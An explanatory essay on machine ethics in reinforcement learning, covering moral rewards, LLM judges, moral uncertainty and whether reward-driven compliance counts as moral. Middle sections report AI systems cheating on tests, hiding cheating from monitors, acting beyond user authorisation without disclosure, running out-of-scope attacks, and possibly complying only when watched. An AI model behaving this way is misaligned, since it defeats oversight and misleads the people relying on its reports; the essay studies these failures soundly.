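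On dilemmas outside the training set, the score for alignment with utilitarianism rose by 0.757 and the score for duty-based ethics rose by 0.450. The scores compare the three theories through a softmax function, which can magnify small differences, so these increases don't measure how many more dilemmas were decided correctly. For example, if a model's raw agreement is 0.6 with one theory and 0.5 with each of the others, a softmax with a temperature of 0.05 gives the first a score of 0.79, compared with 0.33 if all three were equal. Claude, a language model, supplied the correct answers, so the experiment measures agreement with Claude's reading of each theory.

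A designer can also train an agent without a reward. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates the best moves for a self-interested player and for a moral one, then trains GPT-4o to imitate one player or the other. This method still trades off self-interest against morality, but in the formula that generates the training examples.

### Judging by written principles

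A payoff table can represent few real situations. In 2022, Anthropic introduced a broader method called Constitutional AI, which trains a model using a written list of principles. The model first criticises and revises its own answers according to a principle, then trains on the revisions. Next, a model compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and a reward model learns from its choices. In the original system, the reward model learned harmlessness from these choices and helpfulness from human comparisons. The reward given to the learner therefore already combined the two, and the weight of each depended on the mixture of examples.

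Later systems can keep the judge's score as a separate term. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, builds on the work of Tennant and colleagues with the reward

R = R_game + 0.5 R_reasoning

Here Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the learner's reasoning and rates it on four criteria: consistency with duty-based ethics, quality, whether it supports the chosen action, and whether it treats the situation as just a game. The factor of 0.5 is the ethical weight applied to this score. If the score ran from 0 to 1, the weighted score could never outweigh a payoff advantage of more than half a point.

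In Singh's experiments with a model of 27 billion parameters, rewarding the reasoning worked about as well as rewarding the action. Both made the model much harder to sway with instructions to play an immoral character, although role-play as a named fictional character still had a considerable effect. A random reward brought no improvement, so the content of the moral reward mattered. But both moral rewards reduced accuracy on 200 questions about right and wrong, from 78% to 66.5%.

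The judge gave nearly every answer from a model with two billion parameters the same score. Adding the same number to every option's score does not change which option is best, so the moral term made little difference to the model's choices. Singh concludes that such a model learns to produce moral language without changing its behaviour.

### How a judge rewards appearances

Even a judge whose scores do vary can base them only on what it detects. Suppose a model earns 1 point for writing a program that passes a set of tests, but nothing if the judge catches it cheating. It can solve the problem honestly 20% of the time, while cheating always passes the tests. If the judge catches 90% of cheating, cheating earns 0.1 points on average and honest work earns 0.2. But if the model finds a way to cheat that the judge catches only half the time, that method earns 0.5 points on average, more than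 honest work.

Suppose the designer then deducts 1 point whenever the judge catches the model. The trick is now worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so honest work earns more again. But a trick that the judge catches only 10% of the time is still worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Undetected cheating earns the same reward as honest work, so training strengthens both, and a harsher penalty also increases the advantage of avoiding detection. The hospital robot had the same incentive when staff could fine it only for violations they saw.

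With a language model as judge, the learner can also influence the verdict through its wording. Singh suggests that it may pick up features that the judge scores highly, such as length, hedging or the names of ethical theories, or drift towards the judge's moral judgements. Nobody in this experiment had checked those judgements against human ones. The criterion that reasoning must support the action makes such influence harder but does not rule it out. Singh also cites 2025 work by Baker and colleagues in which penalising a model's written reasoning taught it to hide its cheating rather than stop.

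The judge may also contradict itself. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reviews evidence that language models often give inconsistent verdicts on the same moral dilemma, and that superficial changes of wording make this worse. Averaging repeated verdicts would reduce random variation but not a consistent preference for, say, long answers. The problem seems to persist in newer models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported in November that models still fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, which requires a similar kind of judgement to evaluating conduct.

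### Cheating and unauthorised actions in 2026

Recent tests of leading models show how much a task score can depend on breaking rules. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before the model's release in June. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same setup.

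METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on what counted as success:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

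METR does not consider any of these figures robust, but the first and last differ by a factor of more than 20 for the same behaviour, which illustrates why one score is not enough. The figures are not evidence that moral rewards fail, because we cannot tell from them which rewards OpenAI used in training. METR adds that a test's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication.

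In September, OpenAI shelved the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model sometimes acted beyond what users had authorised and did not always disclose what it had done. It had also improved at finishing tasks instead of stopping short, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it overcome obstacles.

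This resembles the conflict between individual and ethical rewards. A missing permission and a faulty program both keep the agent from finishing its task, and a reward for finishing gives it a reason to get around either one. But the resemblance doesn't establish why the model had become worse. OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause, and the press reports give no rates for comparing the model with its predecessor.

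The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, published more detailed results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which it tested on simulated cybersecurity tasks with a defined scope. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, the model's reasoning identified an action as out of scope, but the model took it anyway on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. A better moral classifier would have added little in those runs, because the model had already recognised the limit. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

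### Remedies with measured effects

Leading models cheat at different rates. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, measures this with CheatBench, a test whose authors include Mazeika from the Jiminy Cricket project. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives a cheating probability of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and 75% or more for DeepSeek, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* describes a later comparison by the security company Gray Swan, which found rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

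A capable model therefore doesn't have to cheat often. But neither comparison isolates the effect of a moral reward, because the companies' models differ in many other ways. The two tests also gave different cheating rates for the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, which had a rate of 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. A low rate may also mean that a model hides its cheating well. Mazeika warns that training can inadvertently teach models to evade the programs that monitor them.

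The easiest remedy is an instruction. Mazeika says telling a model to do its own work can sometimes control cheating. In MACHIAVELLI, however, the ethical instruction only reduced the small language model's violations from 104 to 97. Singh found that a safety instruction gave larger models little protection against immoral role-play and sometimes made matters worse.

Improving the judge had a much larger effect in Jiminy Cricket, where correct labels reduced immorality from 1.90 to 0.13. Those labels came from people who had read the games' source code, and no one can annotate every situation that a model with internet access might meet. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that acting only on classifier scores above the threshold led to less immorality and more points than deducting an amount proportional to the score, because it ignored much of the noise in the scores. The proportional deduction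 left immorality at 2.42 and reduced the share of points earned to 3.08%.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to address the model's problems with further reinforcement learning that rewards correct behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% would fit with such training having worked. But that figure covers only 25 test scenarios, which tested whether models exploit a score, not whether they exceed their authority or misreport their work, the faults reported in GPT-6.1 Astra.

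## What if the moral theories to be encoded disagree?

Tennant and colleagues trained one model to follow a duty and another to maximise the total payoff, so they did not have to decide which was right. A designer who releases a single agent has to decide, or find a way for the agent to act without settling the question. Philosophers use the term *moral uncertainty* for dividing one's confidence among several moral theories instead of assuming that one is true. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) recounts two arguments by Bogosian against building a single theory into a machine: moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate, and any one theory is unlikely to give the right answer when disagreement is this wide.

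### Cake or Death

The simplest remedy for uncertainty is to ask. In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (2016), Abel, MacGlashan and Littman study an agent that can ask, using the Cake or Death example from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015).

In this dilemma from the first section, the agent assigns a 50% probability to being in the state "cake", where baking is ethical, and 50% to "death", where killing is ethical. Baking or killing leads to a third state, "end". Asking a companion reveals the true state and earns 0.

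| Policy | If baking is ethical | If killing is ethical | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Asking is best only because it carries no penalty and the calculation does not discount later rewards. If the penalty for asking were more than 0.5, or the discount factor were below 0.75, the agent would kill immediately. Abel and colleagues count it as an advantage that their agent avoids questions with high penalties, since it would not perform horrible medical experiments to find out whether such experiments are wrong. However, the same calculation can also make the agent skip a question it ought to ask.

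Their second example shows how easily this happens. A robot has to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire, and does not know whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. Abel and colleagues conclude that in a fire the robot should ask first, at a penalty of 0.5. But by their own figures, taking a long detour at once yields 5.7, while asking yields 5.2 or 6 depending on the answer. If both answers are equally likely, asking averages 5.6, so the robot takes the detour without asking.

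Armstrong's original problem concerned an agent that avoids asking which moral code is true, even when asking has no penalty. *Cake or death* explains that a naive learner ranks its future actions by its present values. It now values baking at 0.5 and killing at 1.5. Asking is equally likely to lead to either, so it seems to be worth only 1, less than killing without asking. Abel and colleagues avoid this by treating the true moral code as a hidden fact about the world. An answer then changes the agent's estimate of the code but not its goal, so the agent gains nothing by staying ignorant.

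They leave open who should teach the agent. *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility* describes another variant, in which 100 people would answer "cake" and one would answer "death", and the agent finds it easier to cause deaths than to bake cakes. If any one person's answer is enough to decide what the agent should do, the agent has a reason to seek out the person who would answer "death".

This example shows a problem with weighing one moral code against another. If the agent could not ask, it would kill, because 1.5 exceeds 0.5, and it would do so only because the code in favour of killing uses larger numbers. The example cannot show how to weigh morality against self-interest because, as Knoks and Slavkovik point out, acting morally is this agent's only goal.

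### Expected choiceworthiness and the scale problem

Nobody can ask a companion whether utilitarianism is true. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, therefore look for ways to act without an answer. Each theory i has a *choiceworthiness* function, W_i, which scores actions as a reward function does, and a *credence*, C_i, which is the agent's or designer's degree of confidence in the theory. The credences add up to 1. The obvious method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, using the reward

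R = Σ C_i W_i

This is a weighted sum like those in earlier sections, with credences as the weights. It works if all the theories measure choiceworthiness in the same units.

Suppose the agent has 60% confidence in a theory on which action x is better than action y by 1, and 40% in a theory on which y is better by 10. The confidence-weighted sum favours y, by 0.4 × 10 = 4 to 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If the second theory is restated in units ten times larger, its margin becomes 1 and the sum favours x, by 0.6 to 0.4, even though the theory still ranks every action and every gamble as before and the agent's confidence in each theory is unchanged.

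Ecoffet and Lehman produced this reversal in a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to hit several people. Their agent moves around a small grid and can redirect the trolley to a track with one person on it. In their setup, utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology, a rule-based theory, counts only harm the agent causes. When they multiplied the deontological penalty for redirecting by ten, the agent's choices changed considerably.

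They propose a principle of *proportional say*, under which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the size of its numbers. Two voting methods put this into practice. They tested the methods in several trolley problems, with X people on the main track:

| Problem | Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Redirect towards one person | −1 | −1 |
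| | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Double | Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| | Redirect towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | The two classic options | as above | as above |
| | Trigger a disaster | −300 | −10 |

### Nash voting

In *Nash voting*, a separate learner represents each theory and tries to get as much choiceworthiness for it as possible:

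1. Every learner starts the episode with the same budget of votes.
2. At each step, it casts votes of any size for or against each action.
3. The program multiplies the votes by the theory's credence, adds them up and carries out the winning action.
4. It deducts the votes from each learner's budget, scaling them down if a learner has overspent.

Training aims for an equilibrium among the learners. The units no longer matter, because a learner cannot buy more votes by using larger numbers.

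In the classic trolley problem, however, the theory with the higher credence always won, whether one person or ten stood on the track. Each learner used its whole voting budget on its favourite option, even when its preference was slight. Ecoffet and Lehman call this *stakes insensitivity*. It lessened when the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, because the learners then saved votes in case the second problem mattered more.

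Nash voting also failed to produce a compromise. In the double problem, the agent either pushed the man or did nothing. Apart from small artefacts, it never redirected the trolley, although doing so would have avoided the worst outcome for both theories. It sometimes redirected the trolley when the learners had trained without knowing which theory they would face. Training was also often unstable.

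### Variance voting

These faults come from tactical voting, so *variance voting* computes each theory's votes from its actual preferences. An action's total is

Σ C_i × (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / σ_i

Q_i is the action's value under theory i, and μ_i is the average value of all the actions available in that state. σ_i is the theory's typical spread, which is the square root of the variance among its action values, averaged over the states the agent meets. Dividing by σ_i puts the theories on the same scale.

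If the agent's only decision is the double problem with ten people on the main track and equal credences, pushing scores about −0.27, doing nothing −0.21 and redirecting 0.49, so the agent compromises by redirecting. Ecoffet and Lehman's trained agents also compromised whenever the credences were fairly close.

Because σ_i is an average over decisions, the normalised scores still reflect how much is at stake in each one. If the program normalised each choice by itself, a slight preference between two options would count as much as a strong one. In the experiments X varied from 1 to 10, so the utilitarian vote was weak when few people were in danger and strong when many were. With equal credences and no other decisions, the formula redirects the trolley once X exceeds about 6.2. Multiplying the deontological scores by ten also multiplies their spread by ten, so the threshold doesn't change.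 But the averaging makes a theory's influence on one decision depend on what other decisions the agent expects to face.

The agent's choice also depends on options that neither theory favours. Both theories rank the disaster last, yet making it available often changed the choice from redirecting to doing nothing. With X at 10, the utilitarian preference for redirecting shrinks from about 3.5 to 0.06 after normalisation, because most of that theory's spread now comes from the −300, while the deontological preference for doing nothing shrinks only from 2 to 0.22. Deleting options that every theory rejects would help here, but a third theory that favoured the disaster, even with a tiny credence, would bring the option back.

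Arrow's theorem, a result in voting theory, suggests that some such fault is unavoidable. A voting method should never choose B when every theory ranks A above B, and adding a losing option should not change which of the others wins. Any non-random method that always meets both requirements lets a single theory decide every outcome. Variance voting meets the first requirement, and Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but have not proved, that Nash voting meets the second. The theorem does not apply to choosing a theory at random in proportion to its credence, but an agent that did this at every step would eventually act on a theory with a credence of 0.1% that required permanently shutting down the internet.

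Separate value tables cause a further problem, which the hospital robot's two tables also had. In another trolley problem, the agent must lie to a guard before it can push the man. Ordinary Q-learning calculated the utilitarian value of lying as if a push would follow, so the agent often lied and then did not push, which neither theory supports. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by learning values for the actions that the combined policy will actually take.

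Their results illustrate how the methods behave but do not measure how well the methods would work elsewhere. The researchers ran training once per setting, in a tiny grid, and where training was unstable they chose the plot they thought was closest to the equilibrium.

### Who sets the credences?

Ecoffet and Lehman assume that the credences come from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of the people affected. Their agents trained with many different credences, so a designer can change the credences later without retraining. This makes it equally easy to correct a mistake and for an owner to adjust a product's morals.

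The list of theories also affects the result. In a version of Nash voting that Ecoffet and Lehman rejected, a theory's credence determines its budget, and a vote uses up the square of its size. Deontology with 40% credence casts √0.4 ≈ 0.63 votes and loses to utilitarianism with 60%, which casts 0.77. If the designer splits deontology into two variants with 20% each that agree about the case at hand, they cast 0.89 votes between them and win. Weighting the votes by credence instead prevents this, but it doesn't help with theories that are missing from the list. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) urges researchers to draw on ethical systems from cultures around the world, not only on the three main streams of duty, consequences and virtue.

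A public survey can show how many people support each theory, but not how likely each theory is to be true. It may also be a poor guide to a particular case. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a blockaded country. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of scarce insulin. Its rule is to go where someone is in immediate danger. Its utilitarian calculation favours the insulin, but only because the robot lacks the time and computing power to work out that the blockade will probably end soon. They argue that the rule should take precedence here even if most people prefer utilitarianism. In unforeseen situations, the utilitarian calculation can instead take precedence over a rule, as when a ban on vehicles in a park would keep out an ambulance.

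They therefore let credences differ from action to action, so the robot can choose an action that both theories rank lower. Suppose utilitarianism scores the insulin at 10 and the patient at 8, and the rival theory scores them at 2 and 1. Each theory gets a credence of 50% for the patient, but for the insulin, where prediction is unreliable, utilitarianism gets only 10% and the rival gets 90%. The insulin then scores 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and the patient 4.5, so the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil see this as a variant of Simpson's paradox, where a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they don't think it is necessarily a fault. But the reversal depends on an arbitrary zero point. Adding 10 to both of the rival theory's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, yet the insulin then wins by 11.8 to 9.5.

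Vamplew and colleagues discuss another option, giving each stakeholder a separate reward and letting the stakeholders vote on the resulting policies. This takes time and brings in the known problems of voting. A formula fixed in advance is quicker but may reflect only average preferences and neglect minorities. One candidate, Nash social welfare (unrelated to Nash voting), multiplies the stakeholders' utilities. Doubling one person's utilities doubles every policy's product, so the ranking stays the same. But the formula also needs a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to someone's utilities can change the ranking.

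### Language models as scorers

Each theory still has to be turned into scores for real actions, and language models can now do this. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) first train an agent on its task, then fine-tune it ethically with feedback from a language model instead of humans. Their ethical layer does not depend on the task, so a designer could reuse it for other tasks.

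Asking a model to score every action from 0 to 1 under each theory gives the theories the same range but doesn't solve the scale problem. An action that is catastrophic under one theory and a minor discourtesy under another can score 0 under both.

The scorer may also represent some theories better than others. An and Du successfully trained a model towards utilitarian and duty-based reasoning, but its alignment with virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, was highest before training and fell during it. They attribute this to the model's initial bias. Such a bias would skew a panel of theories even before anyone assigned credences to them.

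*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) merges moral scores from several language models, gives more weight to the models it estimates to be reliable, and adjusts weaker models towards the consensus. It tries to distinguish a plausible minority view from a conceptual mistake. This is hard to do from the scores alone, because a model also diverges from the others when it alone is right.

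Language models also tend to be overconfident in moral dilemmas. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues found that reducing the models' confidence brought their decisions closer to people's. This correction is useful for an agent that weighs theories by confidence, though agreement with people does not show which theory is right.

### Can theories without a common scale compromise?

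Putting all theories on the same scale discards information if the sizes of their scores are meaningful. Szabo and Modgil note that a theory with an absolute ban on torture may assign it a negative score ten times as large as a consequentialist theory would. Normalisation removes that difference. Keeping it risks *fanaticism*, where a theory that hardly anyone accepts dominates the result. For example, a theory with a credence of 1% and a margin of 1,000 contributes 10 to the sum, while one with a credence of 99% and a margin of 10 contributes 9.9.

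Ecoffet and Lehman reply that a common scale may be difficult but not impossible to find. Experts could state the values directly, or researchers could infer the scale from what experts say an agent should do in various uncertain cases. This seems worth trying, but the experts' own moral views would influence their judgements, so the scale would not be neutral between the theories.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks the theories, allowing ties, and compares plans through arguments and counterarguments instead of a sum. No one has to convert duties into units of welfare. Between ranks, though, the method may be as rigid as the ranked values discussed earlier.

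A compromise may also satisfy nobody. When the agent in the double problem redirects the trolley, it harms two people by its own act. A utilitarian would have pushed the man, harming one, and a deontologist would have done nothing. Redirecting can still be defended because each theory ranks it above the other's recommendation, so an agent that does not know which theory is true limits its worst mistake. The defence fails for a half-measure that does not lie between the two recommendations, such as lying to the guard and then not pushing the man. This saves no more people than doing nothing and adds a lie, which the deontologist counts against it.

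### Self-interest as one more theory

Cake or Death and the trolley problems have no task reward. A designer who adds one may be tempted to treat it as another moral theory with its own credence, much as PriENE counts egoism among its ethical principles.

Suppose the hospital robot has 60% confidence in a theory that forbids pushing patients aside and 40% in one that favours the short route because the medicine arrives sooner. If each theory's preference is weighted only by the robot's confidence in it, the robot goes around the patients. Now the designer adds the delivery reward as a third theory with 20% and reduces the others in proportion, to 48% and 32%. The short route wins by 52 to 48. It earns the robot only 0.9 more reward, but normalising over a single choice gives that difference the third theory's full 20% weight, and would do the same for a difference of 0.001.

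Egoism is a position in moral philosophy, so a designer could defend some confidence in it, but that confidence should depend on the arguments for egoism, not on how much the hospital wants its deliveries. Knoks and Slavkovik's objection to ranking the agent's task among moral values also applies here, because the delivery reward belongs to the prudential domain. The designer can keep the moral and prudential domains separate by combining only the moral theories into an ethical reward, then relating that reward to the individual one through a weight, a ranking or a constraint. The robot's gain from the short route then doesn't affect the judgment of whether pushing patients is wrong.

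## Does an agent that complies for reward act morally?

Suppose the hospital robot always takes the long route because it would lose 5 points for pushing patients aside. It hurts nobody and fully complies with the moral code, but many people would still hesitate to call its conduct moral. Knoks and Slavkovik address this question by asking what "moral" can mean when it describes an action, a policy or a reward.

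### Four kinds of moral judgement

They distinguish four classes of normative category:

- *Deontic* categories, such as right, wrong, required and forbidden, do not come in degrees. An action is either wrong or it isn't.
- *Evaluative* categories, such as good, bad and better, do come in degrees and allow for a neutral middle.
- *Fittingness* categories, such as justified and appropriate, concern a response to a situation. Someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds fittingly, whereas someone who donates to look good does not.
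- *Reason-based* categories concern what counts for or against an action. That people are dying is a reason to donate.

Each part of a learning system can carry only some of these labels:

| Part of the system | Deontic | Evaluative | Fittingness | Reason-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action in a given state | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward | No | Yes | No | Yes |

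A penalty of 5 can measure how bad an action is or represent a reason against it. It cannot mean "wrong", because wrongness, unlike a penalty, does not come in degrees. As with prudence, an action is morally right if it belongs to the best policy, here the one that accumulates the most moral reward. The first step of the long route brings no reward, but it is morally right because it is part of that policy.

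All these verdicts depend on a standard, which is why Knoks and Slavkovik ask for a separate moral reward function. Without one, "the robot ought to go round" could only mean that going round earns the robot more reward.

The table's standard for fittingness is too weak, though. In the donation example, two people do the same thing, but only one responds fittingly because their motives differ. Knoks and Slavkovik count a learning agent's choice as fitting if it belongs to the optimal policy, a test that the donor who wants to look good would also pass.

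Knoks and Slavkovik's criticism of Abel and colleagues is about why an agent acts. The agent in Cake or Death asks which act is ethical and then does it, but Knoks and Slavkovik call the morality of this policy "incidental" because the agent adopts it to maximise expected reward. As stated, the criticism seems too harsh, because the only reward in that example is the ethical one, so the agent maximises reward by acting morally. But the same program would choose the same policy if the numbers stood for profits. In that sense, the criticism applies to every agent in this field, including those with a separate moral reward.

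### Penalties as prices

One objection is that a penalty puts a price on wrongdoing instead of forbidding it:

1. If a norm forbids an act, the agent's own gain cannot make the act acceptable.
2. An agent with a fixed penalty performs the act whenever its gain exceeds the penalty.
3. Therefore the penalty does not represent the prohibition.

The first premise is plausible. It may be right to break a promise to save a child, but the reason is the child's life, not the rescuer's profit. The second premise follows from arithmetic, and the hospital robot did push patients again once a delivery earned 100 points. An ethical weight large enough to prevent this in one task may be too small in another. Giving norms strict priority answers the argument better, because no delivery reward can then make up for breaking one.

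Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, raise a version of the problem that strict priority does not solve. They argue that an agent trained on scores learns the penalty for a violation if someone notices it. A policy that always complies and one that complies only when someone scores its behaviour act identically in every scored episode, so they receive the same scores and training cannot favour either. Secret tests don't help, because those episodes are scored too. Good scores therefore cannot rule out that a trained agent complies only when watched, though the argument does not establish that trained agents behave this way.

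This becomes a practical problem if we also assume that some of the agent's behaviour goes unscored once it is in use, and that the agent can tell when this happens better than by chance. A simple robot may not be able to tell, but a capable language model has far more information to judge from.

Baum, Binkytė and Jahn propose making violations unavailable to the agent, much as a filter does. They warn that using a trained judge as the filter would bring the problem back, because the agent could learn which violations the judge misses. They therefore want explicit rules at the core, with learned components used only to recognise situations and check actions against the rules.

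### What a total leaves out

The broken dinner promise showed that a single total can hide a reason. A further objection is that it also hides how reasons interact. One reason may outweigh another, but it may also cancel the other or make it irrelevant. A reward records only an amount, so these relations are lost. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) call this the "flattening problem" in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*.

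Suppose the hospital robot loses 3 points for skipping a patient's room, 2 because it promised to visit and 1 because the patient is lonely. If the patient releases it from the promise, the penalty should fall to 1. A robot that has learned only the total of 3 cannot calculate the new penalty. A robot with a separate penalty for each reason could remove the 2 points for the promise, but it would still need a rule that being released from a promise cancels the duty to keep it.

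A defender can reply that the designer could recalculate the score for every state so that the robot always chooses correctly. This may be possible for many moral codes, but philosophers dispute whether every ethical theory can be restated as a ranking of outcomes. Even where it is possible, the designer has done the moral reasoning and the robot has only the results. Reasons also explain and justify what someone did. If a nurse asks why the robot skipped the room, a total of 3 does not explain the choice. The objection therefore leaves open whether a number can produce the right behaviour, but it is sound about explanation and adapting to new cases.

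### Moral worth

Immanuel Kant held that an act has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty. His example is a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers a fair price because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but out of self-interest. If an agent trained on rewards does the right thing only to obtain reward, its conduct has no more moral worth than the shopkeeper's. Adding a separate ethical reward does not obviously change this, since the agent may comply only to obtain that reward as well.

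Reward may explain how an agent came to behave as it does without being what the agent now pursues, so a history of reward doesn't show that the agent acts for reward. Parents praise children for sharing, and some of those children grow into adults who share when nobody praises them. A trained policy can also run without receiving any reward.

One could test this by removing the penalty and changing nothing for the patients. If training continued, the robot would eventually push patients aside, as it did when staff stopped fining it. That suggests it had been responding to the penalty. But people can also lose their scruples in a place that rewards cruelty, so the test does not clearly distinguish the robot from a person.

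The first premise can also be disputed. Some philosophers require only that an agent respond to whatever makes the act right, such as the harm to the patient, even if it never thinks about duty. A machine might be able to meet that standard. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that moral agency requires capacities such as possessing moral concepts and responding to moral reasons, and that an agent can have these without being conscious. If so, the objection has to rest on what the machine responds to, rather than on its lack of feelings.

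The robot's motive doesn't matter to a patient in the corridor if the robot goes around them. Motive matters in practice mainly as evidence of what an agent will do next, because a shopkeeper who is honest only for profit may start to cheat when honesty is no longer profitable. Much of the force of the objection to compliance for reward therefore comes from the worry that the agent will break a norm when doing so brings more reward. The rest is about whether the robot deserves moral credit, which a hospital does not need it to.

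Floridi and Sanders, as Knoks and Slavkovik report, define a moral agent as one whose actions can cause moral good or evil. This definition leaves out motives, so the hospital robot qualifies even in the version that pushes patients. Critics object that the definition also covers simple animals and agents that nobody could hold responsible. Knoks and Slavkovik defend it as a stipulation, because people have good reason to assess and reduce the harm that even crude machines do. That reason justifies judging the robot's behaviour by a moral standard, but it doesn't give the behaviour moral worth.

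### Whose interest is it?

The last objection is that the agent has no self-interest for morality to oppose. The designer chose the delivery reward, and a failed delivery is neither good nor bad for the robot. The apparent conflict between self-interest and morality is then a conflict between two of the designer's aims.

A goal that came from outside can still be the agent's own, since people also owe many of their goals to their upbringing. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung treats agency as a profile with several dimensions, including goal-directedness, autonomy, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A system can score high on some and low on others, so a robot may pursue a goal effectively without acting for reasons. But pursuing a goal does not by itself give the robot a welfare that the goal serves. On that point, the objection seems right about the agents in these experiments.

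The two standards can still be distinguished, because calling the task reward "self-interest" is only a convention. But the objection does shift responsibility to whoever sets the rewards. A hospital that sets the delivery reward at 100 and the penalty at 5 has decided how much its patients' safety counts relative to a delivery, so it can't blame the result on the robot's selfishness.

The objection also rules out a well-known way of deriving morality from self-interest. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that it can be rational to keep agreements even when one could cheat unnoticed. This holds only if others can recognise a trustworthy character better than by chance and exclude cheats from later cooperation. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn argue that a trained policy meets neither condition. Its disposition cannot be inferred from its scores, and it loses nothing by being retrained or replaced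 because it has no lasting interests.

### Agents that act on reasons

If the problem with rewards is that they lose the reasons, one remedy is the reason-based design of Baum and colleagues, in which a nurse could correct the robot by naming a duty and the fact that gives rise to it. Lisa Dargasz's master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, builds and tests this design. Knoks and Slavkovik also count Faroldi's *Reasons-based artificial agents* (2026) among the few approaches in machine ethics that work with reasons of this kind.

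In Dargasz's simulation, an agent carries a package across a river by a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the water, and if the agent collides with someone on the bridge, that person falls in too. The agent can learn two *default rules*, which link a fact to a duty unless something stronger intervenes: if someone is on the bridge, do not push them, and if someone is in the water, rescue them. At each step:

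1. The simulation tells the agent which morally relevant facts hold, and these trigger the matching rules.
2. The agent checks whether any single next action would satisfy all the resulting duties. If not, the higher-ranked rule prevails, and the agent chooses at random between conflicting rules without a ranking.
3. If a duty to achieve something remains, such as a rescue, a neural network trained for that purpose takes control.
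4. If only prohibitions remain, a *moral shield* removes the unsafe actions, and the network trained for deliveries chooses among the rest.
5. If a judge objects, the agent adds the rule that the judge supplies and ranks it above the ones it has just followed.

The procedure as published only adds rankings and never removes any. Two judges who disagreed could therefore leave each rule ranked above the other.

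The rescue network in this design still learns from a reward for getting everyone out of the water, but that reward does not decide whether the agent attempts a rescue. The agent sets its package aside because it has a rule for when someone is in the water, and an observer can read that rule.

### The bridge tests

Dargasz compared this agent with one trained with an ethical weight, calculated by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method. In each test the agents made 1,000 trips:

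| Map | Agent | Trips with someone in the water | Rescues | People pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | Reason-based | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| | Weighted reward | 874 | 874 | 0 |
| Second map | Reason-based | 537 | 536 | 17 |
| | Weighted reward | 877 | 877 | 0 |
| Second map, dangerous spot moved | Reason-based | 396 | 99 | 0 |
| | Weighted reward | 791 | 61 | 7 |

Both agents completed every delivery. On the maps where they had trained, the weighted agent did better. It rescued everyone without pushing anybody, because it had learned that it could wait a moment for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. The reason-based agent pushed someone whenever its duties conflicted, because the judge had taught it to put rescue first.

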